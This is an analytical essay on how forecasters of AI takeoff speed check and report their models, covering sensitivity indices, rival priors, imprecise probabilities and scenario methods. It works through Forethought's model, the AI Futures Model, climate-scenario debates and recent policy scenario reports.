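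Davidson had a reason for some link between the gaps above and below 20%, since tasks bunched together above 20% may well be bunched together below it too. But the code also didn't match his written view. He expected the gap between 1% and 20% to be at least roughly as big as the gap between 20% and 100%, while the formula always made the gap between zero and 20% half as big. Matching the code to his view brought full automation forward by a little over two years. Tabulating the implied requirements before the first run would have exposed the mismatch.

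Davidson had reported that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means that full automation arrives earlier. The critic argued that this holds in the model when only the gap changes. In the world, whatever makes the last tasks slow to automate may also make it harder for AI to replace human researchers, in which case a slow takeoff can come with a later arrival. More generally, the critic concluded, a result from changing one input alone holds outside the model only if nothing else changes with that input.

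A model can behave surprisingly without being wrong. A user of the AI Futures Model changed a setting for the stage before AI automates coding, so that successive doublings of AI's coding time horizon no longer got easier. The later stage, from automated coding to superintelligence, then took more than four years instead of 2.7. A member of the model's team delayed automated coding to almost the same date in a different way, by using a longer initial doubling time, and the later stage took just as long. Most of the effect probably came from the later date, because computing power in the model is growing more slowly by then.

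### Dividing the uncertainty among the inputs

Saltelli and colleagues distinguish *uncertainty analysis*, which measures how uncertain a prediction is, from *sensitivity analysis*, which finds the inputs responsible. The standard tool for the second job is the Sobol index. If Y is the model's output and X one of its inputs, the index is

Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

For each value of X, the output is averaged over all the other inputs. The index is the variance of those averages as a share of the output's total variance. A total index also includes the variance from X's interactions with other inputs. Unlike the one-at-a-time method, both indices let the other inputs vary.

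An example from earlier in the report can be worked by hand. Suppose r is either 0.72 or 1.68, with p changing along with it, and the initial speed-up is either 5 or 45. With a speed-up of 5, the first year brings about 1.7 years of progress at the lower r and 8 at the higher r. With a speed-up of 45, it brings about 4 and 9. If the four combinations are equally likely, the variance is 8.8. The average is 2.85 at the lower r and 8.5 at the higher r, and this difference accounts for 91% of the variance. The average is 4.85 at the lower speed-up and 6.5 at the higher one, which accounts for 8%. The interaction between r and the speed-up accounts for the remaining 1%.

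These shares stop making sense when the inputs are correlated. They are correlated here because both depend on the weight of labour in research. In the extreme case, only the 1.7-year and nine-year outcomes can occur. Knowing either input is then enough to predict the outcome, so each has an index of 100%. The two add up to 200%, which leaves minus 100% for the remainder that should measure interaction. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) reports the general problem that first-order effects can add up to more than the total variance, and *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) notes that interaction indices can be negative when inputs are correlated.

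Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, recommend a measure borrowed from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among the members of a team. The analyst adds the inputs one by one in every possible order, records how much variance each explains when it arrives, and averages over the orders. The resulting shares are never negative and always add up to 100%. With two inputs there are only two orders:

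| Correlation | Sobol index, r | Sobol index, speed-up | Shapley effect, r | Shapley effect, speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 8% | 92% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 93% | 28% | 83% | 17% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Even a modest correlation of 0.3 more than triples the speed-up's Sobol index. The Shapley effects stay interpretable, but they don't identify causes. At a correlation of 1 they assign both inputs equal shares of the variance, although in these equations r accounts for nearly all of the speeding up or slowing down. If labour's weight drives both inputs, making it a separate input with its own index is clearer.

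Someone worried about very fast takeoff may need to know which inputs produce it, rather than which inputs account for most of the variance. Iooss and Prieur list this as a separate purpose of sensitivity analysis, called factor mapping. The simplest version sorts the runs into those with at least ten years of progress in one year and those without, then compares the inputs of the two groups. The resulting ranking can differ from the ranking by variance, and it depends on the threshold. For example, p matters more for progress within four months than within a year.

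A ranking is most useful for deciding where to spend effort. *Survey of Sampling-Based Methods for Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis* (Helton, Johnson and colleagues, 2006) calls the input distributions the most important part of such an analysis. It suggests starting with crude ones to find out which inputs matter, then studying those inputs properly and running the analysis again. Most of its examples come from a 31-input model of an underground store for radioactive waste, where studying every input to the same standard would have been expensive. The procedure can mislead in takeoff models because an input's index depends on the width of its prior, so an input can look unimportant only because the modeler was overconfident about it.

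### Repeating the run with rival priors

Gelman and colleagues show how much a conclusion can depend on the prior even when there are data. A published study of about 3,000 people had found that the most attractive parents were eight percentage points more likely to have daughters, with a standard error of 3.3. A uniform prior on the difference gives a 99.2% chance that such parents are more likely to have daughters. But the proportion of girls at birth is very stable, and differences between groups rarely exceed half a percentage point. If the prior is set so that half a point is a typical difference, the estimate falls from eight points to 0.2, and the chance that the difference is above zero falls to about 64%. If a typical difference is a tenth of a point, the chance is 53%. The data were too weak to have much effect on any prior consistent with what was already known.

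For r after full automation there are no data at all, so differences between priors pass straight into the forecast. Using the thresholds from the previous section (an r of about 1 for three years of progress in one and about 2.2 for ten, with the other inputs at their medians), five priors that somebody could defend give these results:

| Prior on r | Three years in one | Ten years in one |
|---|---|---|
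| Log-uniform, 0.4 to 3.6 (Forethought) | 58% | 22% |
| Flat over r, same range | 81% | 44% |
| Flat over 1/r, same range | 33% | 8% |
| Lognormal, 90% range of 0.27 to 5.3 | 58% | 25% |
| Log-uniform around 0.79, width factor 3 | 39% | 3% |

The median in the last row comes from the AI Futures Model, as explained below. The three-year figure varies by a factor of two and a half, and the ten-year figure by a factor of about fourteen. The priors are not equally good, and the two flat ones arguably deserve less weight. But the three that are smooth or flat on a log scale still range from 3% to 25% for ten years in one, mainly because their medians differ. A modeler who publishes only the first row leaves out the variation between priors, which is larger than the uncertainty within that row.

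The website for Davidson's 2023 model included an ordinary Monte Carlo run, an aggressive one, and an analysis of which parameters mattered most. In the ordinary run, based on Davidson's own beliefs, the median time from automating 20% of cognitive work in the economy to automating all of it was 2.9 years. A tenth of the simulations took less than 0.8 years and a tenth took more than 12.5. Publishing the aggressive run as well was good practice because readers could see what a second set of beliefs implied under the same equations. But those equations included the link between easy and hard tasks that the critic later objected to, and rerunning a model with other priors cannot reveal a fault that every run shares.

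### The AI Futures Model

When the AI Futures Project released its model in December 2025, it wrote that only some of the parameter values are based on data and that "the rest are intuitive guesses". The model is a good test case for these checks because it comes with a condition for acceleration, a sensitivity analysis and a record of how its makers changed the output by hand.

Its main engine is research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Software S improves according to

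Ṡ = S^(1−β) × research taste × experiment throughput

where β again measures how much harder improvements become. Throughput is the number of experiments a project can carry out, which depends on coding labour and computing power. Suppose both stop growing, so that better taste is the only source of acceleration. The model makes taste rise as a power of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, and m is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles once. With the chips fixed, taste grows as S^m, and the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(m−β). If m is greater than β, each doubling comes faster than the last, and the project calls this a taste-only singularity. The ratio m/β does the same job as r in Forethought's model.

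With Eli Lifland's median inputs, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so m/β is 0.79. Each doubling of AI's contribution to the pace of research then takes about 20% longer than the one before, so taste alone doesn't produce acceleration. But it does in 38% of his simulations, and in 17% the ratio is roughly 2 or more, at least as strong as the median in the project's earlier takeoff model for AI 2027.

With a median of 0.79 and Forethought's width factor of 3, the width formula from the previous section gives a log-uniform prior a 39% chance of a ratio above 1. This is almost the same as Lifland's 38%, so most of the gap between his estimate and Forethought's 58% comes from his lower median. But the same prior gives only an 8% chance of a ratio above 2, while Lifland's inputs give 17%, because his wider spread makes very strong acceleration more likely.

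#### The slope of research taste

In the sensitivity analysis, the time from automated coding to superintelligence depends most on the taste slope, which is how fast AI's taste improves as effective compute grows. The slope is measured in standard deviations of taste among human researchers. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, is 3.7 times as good at choosing experiments as the median researcher, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. At Lifland's median m, a tenfold increase in effective compute moves AI up by about 1.35 standard deviations. For m to equal β, the same increase would have to move AI up by about 1.7.

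Whether a software feedback loop slows down or accelerates therefore depends on a difference of about a third of a standard deviation of human talent per order of magnitude. Nobody has measured AI's research taste nearly that precisely. The project estimated the slope from how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures, and AI may not improve at choosing experiments at the same rate.

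A prior predictive check can also look further up the same scale, where an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would choose experiments about 45 times as well. No researcher has ever been that far above the median, so it is unclear whether experiments that much better exist. The model includes limits on taste, which lower the figure for very capable systems, but the level of those limits is another guess.

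Another influential input is how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour but limited computing power. Its 90% interval runs from 2.0 to 201 times the present pace. A modest disagreement about the importance of computing power can produce this wide range, because the model combines coding labour and compute with a formula in which neither can fully replace the other. If we normalise today's inputs to 1 and hold the formula's substitution setting at its median, the lower figure corresponds to a weight of 0.90 on compute and the upper one to a weight of 0.44. Many people who would accept a range of 0.44 to 0.90 for the weight would object to a range of 2 to 201 for the speed, so it is sensible to ask experts about the speed.

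#### Adjusting the output by judgment

Lifland does not adopt the model's results as they stand. These are his probabilities for the time from automated coding to superintelligence:

| Time taken | Model with Lifland's inputs | After his adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Under one year | 26% | 30% |
| One to three years | 17% | 30% |
| Over three years | 57% | 40% |

The median falls from about five years to about two. He moves most of the shifted probability into the middle row and very little to the fastest takeoffs. His two main reasons concern what the model omits. It leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which could matter within a year or so. It also ignores the possibility that projects with abundant AI labour would switch to research that needs less computing power. He expects unknown mistakes in the model to point towards slower takeoff, but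 thinks other considerations outweigh them.

The first reason concerns a gap in the model's equations, not its priors. No setting for the taste slope can stand in for new chip factories, and until someone writes the missing equations, adjusting by hand is better than ignoring the omission. For the second reason, Lifland could have changed the priors and rerun the model, which already has inputs for how badly a shortage of compute holds research back. Changing the final probabilities instead leaves the 38% and the ceiling's range of 2 to 201 as they were, and anyone who changes another input gets results without the correction. A rerun would also show how many of the 17 percentage points the second reason can account for, which the adjusted figures don't show.

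Still, publishing both columns is much better than building the judgment into the inputs without saying so, because a reader who rejects Lifland's reasons can go back to 43% for takeoff within three years.

When a model clashes with intuition, a predictive check does not show which is wrong. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo faced this problem with the model's forecast of when AI will automate coding, and wrote that the mistake was probably in his intuitions. He mostly followed the model, adding a year to its median of 2029 to get 2030. On takeoff he trusted the model less and moved some probability towards faster outcomes. He also questioned why an early start tends to go with a fast takeoff in the simulations. He could see a reason for the opposite, since a late start would mean far more computing power was in place when takeoff began. A modeler can see a pattern like this only by plotting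 two outputs against each other.

#### What changed in 2026

In January 2026 the project corrected the published comparison with its AI 2027 forecasts, which made the new model's coding dates slightly later and its takeoff a little slower. Later that year Kokotajlo changed a more important input, the length of task that AI must handle before it can replace a project's whole coding staff. The model predicts when coding will be automated by extending the trend in AI's time horizon to this threshold. Kokotajlo cut his threshold from three years to one, while Lifland had used about 125 years.

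No one has measured anything close to these values. The longest tasks in METR's collection take people around 16 hours, and a working year is about 2,000 hours. Lowering the required horizon from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings. If each doubling takes five and a half months, Lifland's median for the recent pace, automated coding arrives almost nine months sooner. Lowering it from 125 years to three removes 5.4 doublings, or about two and a half years. The effects are smaller if doublings get easier as horizons lengthen, as both men expect.

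Lowering the threshold also affects the takeoff forecast. It moves automated coding to an earlier date, when computing power in the model is growing faster, and this shortens the time from automated coding to superintelligence. It also makes the automation curve steeper. A revised opinion about the required length of coding tasks can therefore make takeoff faster in the model without any new evidence about research taste. Rerunning the new version with the old threshold would separate this effect from the effect of new evidence.

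## Reporting one probability, a range of answers or conditional scenarios

After the checks, the modeler has to choose how to report the results. They can give a single probability from one prior, or the lowest and highest probabilities across several defensible priors. They can also publish conditional scenarios, which are results for stated input values with no probability attached to those values.

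Here is one result in all three forms, for the event that ten years of AI progress happen within a year once AI has taken over AI research:

| Form | What the reader gets |
|---|---|
| One probability | The chance is 18%. |
| Lowest and highest probability | The chance is between 3% and 44%, depending on the prior for r, the returns to software research. |
| Conditional scenario | It happens if r is above about 2.2, given an initial speed-up of 8, a p of 0.3 and effective limits 11 years of progress away. |

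The first row is Forethought's simulation result. The range in the second row comes from the five priors on r compared in the previous section, with the other inputs at their medians. A reader of the first row will conclude that the event is unlikely, while a reader of the second will conclude that nobody knows how likely it is. A reader of the third row can't conclude anything without an opinion about r.

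Even the single probability is conditional. Besides a constant supply of chips, Forethought assumes that the company never pauses to understand what its AI has done, to make it safe or to assess legal risk, and that more effective compute keeps improving capabilities as much as it has in recent years. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of a pause long enough to prevent the event should halve the 18% before using it as a forecast.

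### Results at fixed values of r

Alongside its probabilities, Forethought plotted the path of AI progress for r at 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4. With the other inputs at their medians, the doubling-time rule gives these figures:

| r | AI progress in the first year | Time needed for three years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 years | about 12 years |
| 1.2 | 4.4 years | 7.4 months |
| 2.4 | about 10 years | 3.2 months |

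At r = 0.6, three years' worth of progress takes more than three years because the model holds computing power constant, and progress from software improvements alone soon slows.

A set of scenarios has no probabilities, but choosing which values to include is still a judgment. Forethought plotted the initial speed-up at 2, 8 and 32, which covers its whole prior. The values it plotted for r leave out 18% of the prior above the highest and 18% below the lowest. Someone comparing the two graphs by eye would therefore underestimate how much r matters relative to the speed-up.

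Forethought also put a calculator online where readers can enter their own ranges. After a reader questioned Davidson's upper figure for how far software could improve beyond human learning, he used the calculator to test the effect of raising it from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, while the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from about 15% to about 25%. The chance of fifteen years of progress within four months rose from almost nothing to about 10%.

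A calculator gives one answer at a time. A table of thresholds lets readers see many at once and look up the row that matches their own view:

| Initial speed-up | r needed for three years of progress in the first year | r needed for ten years of progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 32 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

(These figures assume a p of 0.3 and limits 11 years away. Forethought's percentages count any one-year period in a run, so a slow start followed by rapid acceleration can also qualify.)

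The initial speed-up matters a lot for making three years of progress in one, but hardly at all for making ten, provided it is at least 4. Two people who disagree about whether the speed-up will be 8 or 32 can therefore agree on what ten years of progress in one would require. They would do better to argue about how far away the limits are. If the limits are 16 years of progress away instead of 11, an r of 1.5 is enough at a speed-up of 8, and if they are less than ten years away, no value of r is enough. The 18% reflects all of this, but readers cannot recover it from that number alone.

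### The lowest and highest probability

Robust Bayesian analysis, which the statistician James Berger did much to develop in the 1980s, treats any single prior as an approximation. The analyst defines a class of priors, repeats the calculation across that class and reports the lowest and highest answers.

A popular class keeps most of the original prior and lets the rest go anywhere. If the original prior gives an event probability P, and a share ε of the weight can move to any other distribution, the probability lies between

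(1 − ε)P and (1 − ε)P + ε

For P = 18%, a share ε of 10% gives a range of 16% to 26%, and a share of 20% gives 14% to 34%. The range is always as wide as ε, so the reader can see how much doubt the modeler has allowed for. It extends further above 18% than below it because a probability under 50% has more room to rise than to fall.

Peter Walley argued in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) that a range can be the full and correct description of what someone believes, whereas Berger's approach assumes there is a right prior that the analyst has not managed to identify. For Walley, the lower probability is the most a person would pay for a ticket worth £1 if the event happens, and the upper probability is the least they would accept for selling one. With a range of 3% to 44%, they would buy at 3 pence or less, sell at 44 pence or more, and decline to trade at prices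 in between.

Treating the two priors as a set avoids the guaranteed loss that came from using a flat prior on r for one bet and a flat prior on 1/r for another. Someone who does this pays the lower price for each ticket, 32.5 pence for one on acceleration and 19 pence for one against it. The pair costs 51.5 pence and returns £1.

A range also responds to evidence, provided the set of priors is not too large. Under the five priors, the chance of acceleration ranges from 33% to 81%. If someone measured r at 1.5 with a typical error of a factor of 1.5, the range would narrow to 72–92%.

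The usual objection is that a wide set of priors gives little information. The set of all possible priors on r between 0.4 and 3.6 gives every event that depends on r a range of 0% to 100%. No measurement narrows that range, because the set includes priors that are certain of a single value, which data cannot change. The modeler therefore has to exclude some priors, and this takes the same kind of judgment as choosing one. For example, the 44% in the opening table comes from the prior that is flat over r, and without that prior the highest figure is 25%. A reader who sees only "3% to 44%" could easily mistake both numbers for established figures.

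### The dispute over emission scenarios

Climate scientists have argued for about 25 years over whether scenarios should come with probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, without assigning them probabilities or describing any as the most likely.

In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected to presenting scenarios without probabilities. He agreed that policymakers should decide which risks are acceptable, but thought they needed to know the odds to do so. If the experts who wrote the scenarios did not estimate the odds, he argued, people who knew less would.

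That happened within months. In July 2001, two climate scientists needed probabilities for a warming projection, so they treated the 35 complete scenarios as equally likely. Their 90% range for warming between 1990 and 2100 was 1.7 to 4.9°C. Equal weighting is another use of the principle of indifference and has the same weakness. If the scenario writers had produced five more variations on a high-emission story, the projected warming would have been higher.

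Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied to Schneider in *Nature* that year and refused to supply probabilities. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements, but nobody can repeat a century of social and economic history. They feared that invented expert opinion would replace an admission of uncertainty.

Part of their argument carries over to takeoff, since r after full automation has no record of past frequencies either. But emissions depend largely on what people decide to do, whereas r depends mostly on how hard software is to improve. A modeler can have a degree of belief about that, just as a geologist can about an undrilled oil field. It makes sense to give probabilities for r and the effective limits but to keep decisions, such as whether a company pauses and how many chips it buys, as separate scenarios,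 because the forecast's readers may be the ones making them. Forethought's assumption that nobody pauses fits this division, although readers of the headline figure may not notice the assumption.

#### How a label became a forecast

The next generation of climate scenarios also came without probabilities. Emissions in RCP8.5, the highest of the four main pathways, were near the top of the range that researchers had published for a world without climate policy. Many studies nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual", and journalists and policymakers took its consequences to be what would happen if nothing changed.

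Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this reading in a 2020 comment in *Nature*. RCP8.5 required a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century and led to almost 5°C of warming, while they thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C. They asked researchers to label it an unlikely worst case. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that year that total emissions since 2005 had matched RCP8.5 to within 1%, and that it was still the best match for the period up to 2050. The two positions are partly compatible, because emissions can follow a pathway for decades and then fall well below it.

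Although the pathways had no probabilities attached, people still treated one as the most likely because of its label, and few examined that judgment. Takeoff scenarios carry the same risk. A scenario called "progress continues" sounds like the default, however likely its authors think it is.

### Looking for the conditions under which a policy fails

Robust decision making lets people use scenarios without first agreeing on probabilities. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out at RAND, an American research organisation, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). The analyst starts with a proposed policy and runs a model with hundreds or thousands of combinations of inputs. An algorithm then looks for simple conditions shared by the runs in which the policy fails. Next, the analyst tries to find a change that would help under those conditions and tests the new version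 in the same way. Decision-makers consider probabilities only at the end, when they ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be to justify a more expensive policy.

A water agency in Southern California used the method on its long-term plan. The plan did badly when much less rain fell, climate change cut imported water more than expected, and less rain seeped into the groundwater, all at the same time. The agency could watch for that combination without assigning it a probability.

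Here is how the method would work for takeoff. Suppose a regulator reviews an AI company's systems every six months and can cope unless three years of progress happen before the first review. In the Forethought model, halving the time available has the same effect as halving the initial speed-up, so the threshold table already contains the answer:

| Initial speed-up | Six-monthly reviews fail if r is above | Monthly reviews fail if r is above |
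|---|---|---|
| 2 | never | never |
| 4 | 2.8 | never |
| 8 | 1.3 | never |
| 16 | 1.0 | never |
| 32 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Monthly reviews deal with almost every case in which six-monthly reviews fail, but the regulator still has to decide whether they are worth the money. Suppose they cost £1 million more and missing a takeoff costs £20 million. Monthly reviews are then worth having if the chance of a miss is above 5%. At a speed-up of 8, a miss requires an r above 1.3, and the chance of that ranges from about 20% to about 70% across the five priors. All of these values are above 5%, so people can agree on monthly reviews even if they disagree about the prior.

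If missing a takeoff costs only £2 million, the break-even probability is 50% and the priors support different decisions. A regulator who wants to limit the worst expected loss would choose monthly reviews, since 70% of £2 million is more than £1 million. One who trusts the lowest probability would keep six-monthly reviews. Walley's theory also allows the answer that neither option is better on present knowledge. Forethought's single prior puts the chance at about 46%, which is below break-even, so a regulator who relied on it would keep six-monthly reviews. Raising that probability by just over four percentage points would reverse the decision.

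The analyst still has to judge which ranges of inputs to test, and the method will miss any failure outside them. If a policy has to work for every combination of inputs, including an extreme value of r will rule out every affordable option. But the regulator doesn't need a full distribution for r, only a view on whether values above 1.3 are likely enough to matter. People with evidence about r can address that question directly.

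### Whether a number gives a false impression of knowledge

Unlike bare scenarios, numbers can suggest too much precision, because a guess looks much like a measurement after someone runs it through a simulation. Readers argued about this with Davidson in an online discussion when he posted Forethought's paper.

One reader thought the model was far more detailed than its inputs justified. The reader asked why the gain from a fundamentally better learning algorithm should stop at 30 times and not 300, or three million. Half of the evidence for the initial speed-up came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess. The reader accepted that crude estimates can be useful, but thought the paper understated how crude these were. The paper used a Monte Carlo simulation and the vocabulary of growth economics, and Davidson had announced it as a study of "exactly" how dramatic an intelligence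 explosion would be. The reader thought most people who wanted an answer would never read the paper closely and would assume it contained more evidence than it did.

Davidson answered that the model itself was only four lines of code, and that the paper was long because he had tried to estimate each input from as many angles as possible. In it, he had also told readers not to trust the exact numbers. An earlier draft had more warnings, which he cut after reviewers called them excessive. He now thought he should have ignored the reviewers. He removed the word "exactly" and added a sentence near the top saying that guesswork and subjective judgment had significantly influenced the results.

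He would not give up the simulation because, he said, without it he would have understood less well what his own best guesses implied, and nobody else could have tried different guesses. Another participant replied that when the inputs are so uncertain, an openly intuitive guess is better than a sophisticated process.

Davidson makes the stronger case on this last point. Someone who guesses the final answer directly still has beliefs about r and the limits, but other people can't inspect them. The simulation let a reader challenge one number, the upper limit, and let Davidson report what changed.

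On presentation, though, the first reader was largely right. The added warning only partly deals with the problem, because readers cannot tell from a general warning about uncertainty which way the answer might be wrong. Davidson was more informative in the same discussion, where he agreed that his uncertainty about the limits was much greater than the simulation allowed for, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. Forethought could have included this with the headline figure by writing "about 20%, or nearer 30% if the limits could be much further away."

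People also tend to repeat a probability without its assumptions. They will quote "a 20% chance of ten years of progress in one", but few will add that it assumes full automation, constant computing power and no pauses. A conditional scenario is harder to separate from its assumptions because it makes no sense without them, which is useful when the audience will see only one sentence.

### How takeoff appears in recent policy documents

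Governments have mostly chosen scenarios. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes four that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, developed for the year 2030:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quick at tasks that take people hours, but unreliable | Speed of passenger aircraft |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant | Discovery of antibiotics |
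| Progress continues | Able to do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Equal or superior to people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing |

The document calls all four scenarios plausible and does not rank them. It warns against both underestimating new capabilities and overreacting to technical advances that may not matter in practice, and concludes that governments need contingency plans for several scenarios. That advice is sensible, but a finance ministry with one budget cannot prepare equally for a stall and for human-level AI. It must decide how much to spend on each, and any division of the money implies rough probabilities.

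The same chapter gives probabilities, but not for these scenarios. A pilot study asked forecasters how likely it was that, within the next few years, two years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records. The estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, presumably among the superforecasters, since the specialists' estimate was already higher.

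The conditional estimate is the most useful of the three because it separates doubt that AI will be able to do the research from doubt that takeoff would follow. A low overall figure can reflect both. If one person held both the 8% and the 18%, the chance they gave to AI outperforming researchers on such projects could be at most 8/18, or 44%, though medians from a group need not satisfy this limit. Forethought's 57% for three years of progress in one year assumes full automation, so it does not contradict an overall figure of 8% or 20%.

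The best-known takeoff scenarios from a European think tank are slightly older. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents these scenarios, by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), to policymakers as a way to stress-test their plans. The five scenarios, each with two endings, range from Plateau, in which AI runs into technical limits, to Take-off, in which automated research leads to superintelligence. They differ mainly in whether automated research speeds up progress and whether one developer or many control the technology.

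According to its account of the method, the Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it. It wanted readers to think about each possibility and the decisions that lead there, rather than about which was most probable. The team began with nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations, and discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Discarding the implausible ones already requires a judgment of probability. The team also left out futures in which powerful open models are available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy, not because it considered those futures unlikely. Counting the scenarios therefore gives a misleading estimate of likelihoods.

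The grid is also too coarse to show how fast takeoff would be. One of the nine questions is whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. In the Forethought model, an r of 1.2 gives 4.4 years of progress in the first year, and an r of 2.4 gives about ten. Both would count as a "yes". The team considered a question about a jump from half-automated research to superintelligence in under a month, but dropped it from the final nine.

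One of the early figures in the Take-off scenario was an ordinary forecast, though readers could easily take the scenario for the extreme case. The Centre illustrated each scenario with scores on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks on which 1 represents a strong human solution. The Take-off score for the end of 2025 was 1.21, exactly the median prediction at the time on the forecasting site Metaculus. That match doesn't make the scenario's later events likely, but readers need this kind of information to judge how far a scenario departs from what forecasters expect.

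Britain's Government Office for Science describes the scenarios in its *AI 2030 Scenarios* as tools for testing policy and "not predictions". It hopes that departments will use them as a shared baseline. It replaced its 2023 set because AI capabilities, investment and geopolitics had changed so much. A forecaster can record such changes gradually, for example by raising an estimate from 20% to 30%, but a scenario without a probability can only be kept, rewritten or dropped.

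Epoch AI chose the conditional form for its GATE model of AI and the economy. Users can change the inputs in an online version, and Epoch AI says the results are conditional forecasts, not its own predictions. It recommends using the model to study general patterns, considers the exact quantities much less reliable, and suggests checking whether a surprising result holds when the inputs change slightly. This is a fair way to publish a model its makers only partly believe, but it leaves readers without the opinion of the people who know the model best, and many readers will treat the default settings as that opinion.

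A scenario can be paired with a probability. Forethought compared its simulation with AI 2027 and estimated a roughly 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would be faster than the median forecast behind that scenario. The comparison is rough and depends on all the simulation's priors. Still, readers of the scenario learn that events would probably unfold more slowly on one published set of assumptions, and they can change those assumptions to see whether that still holds.
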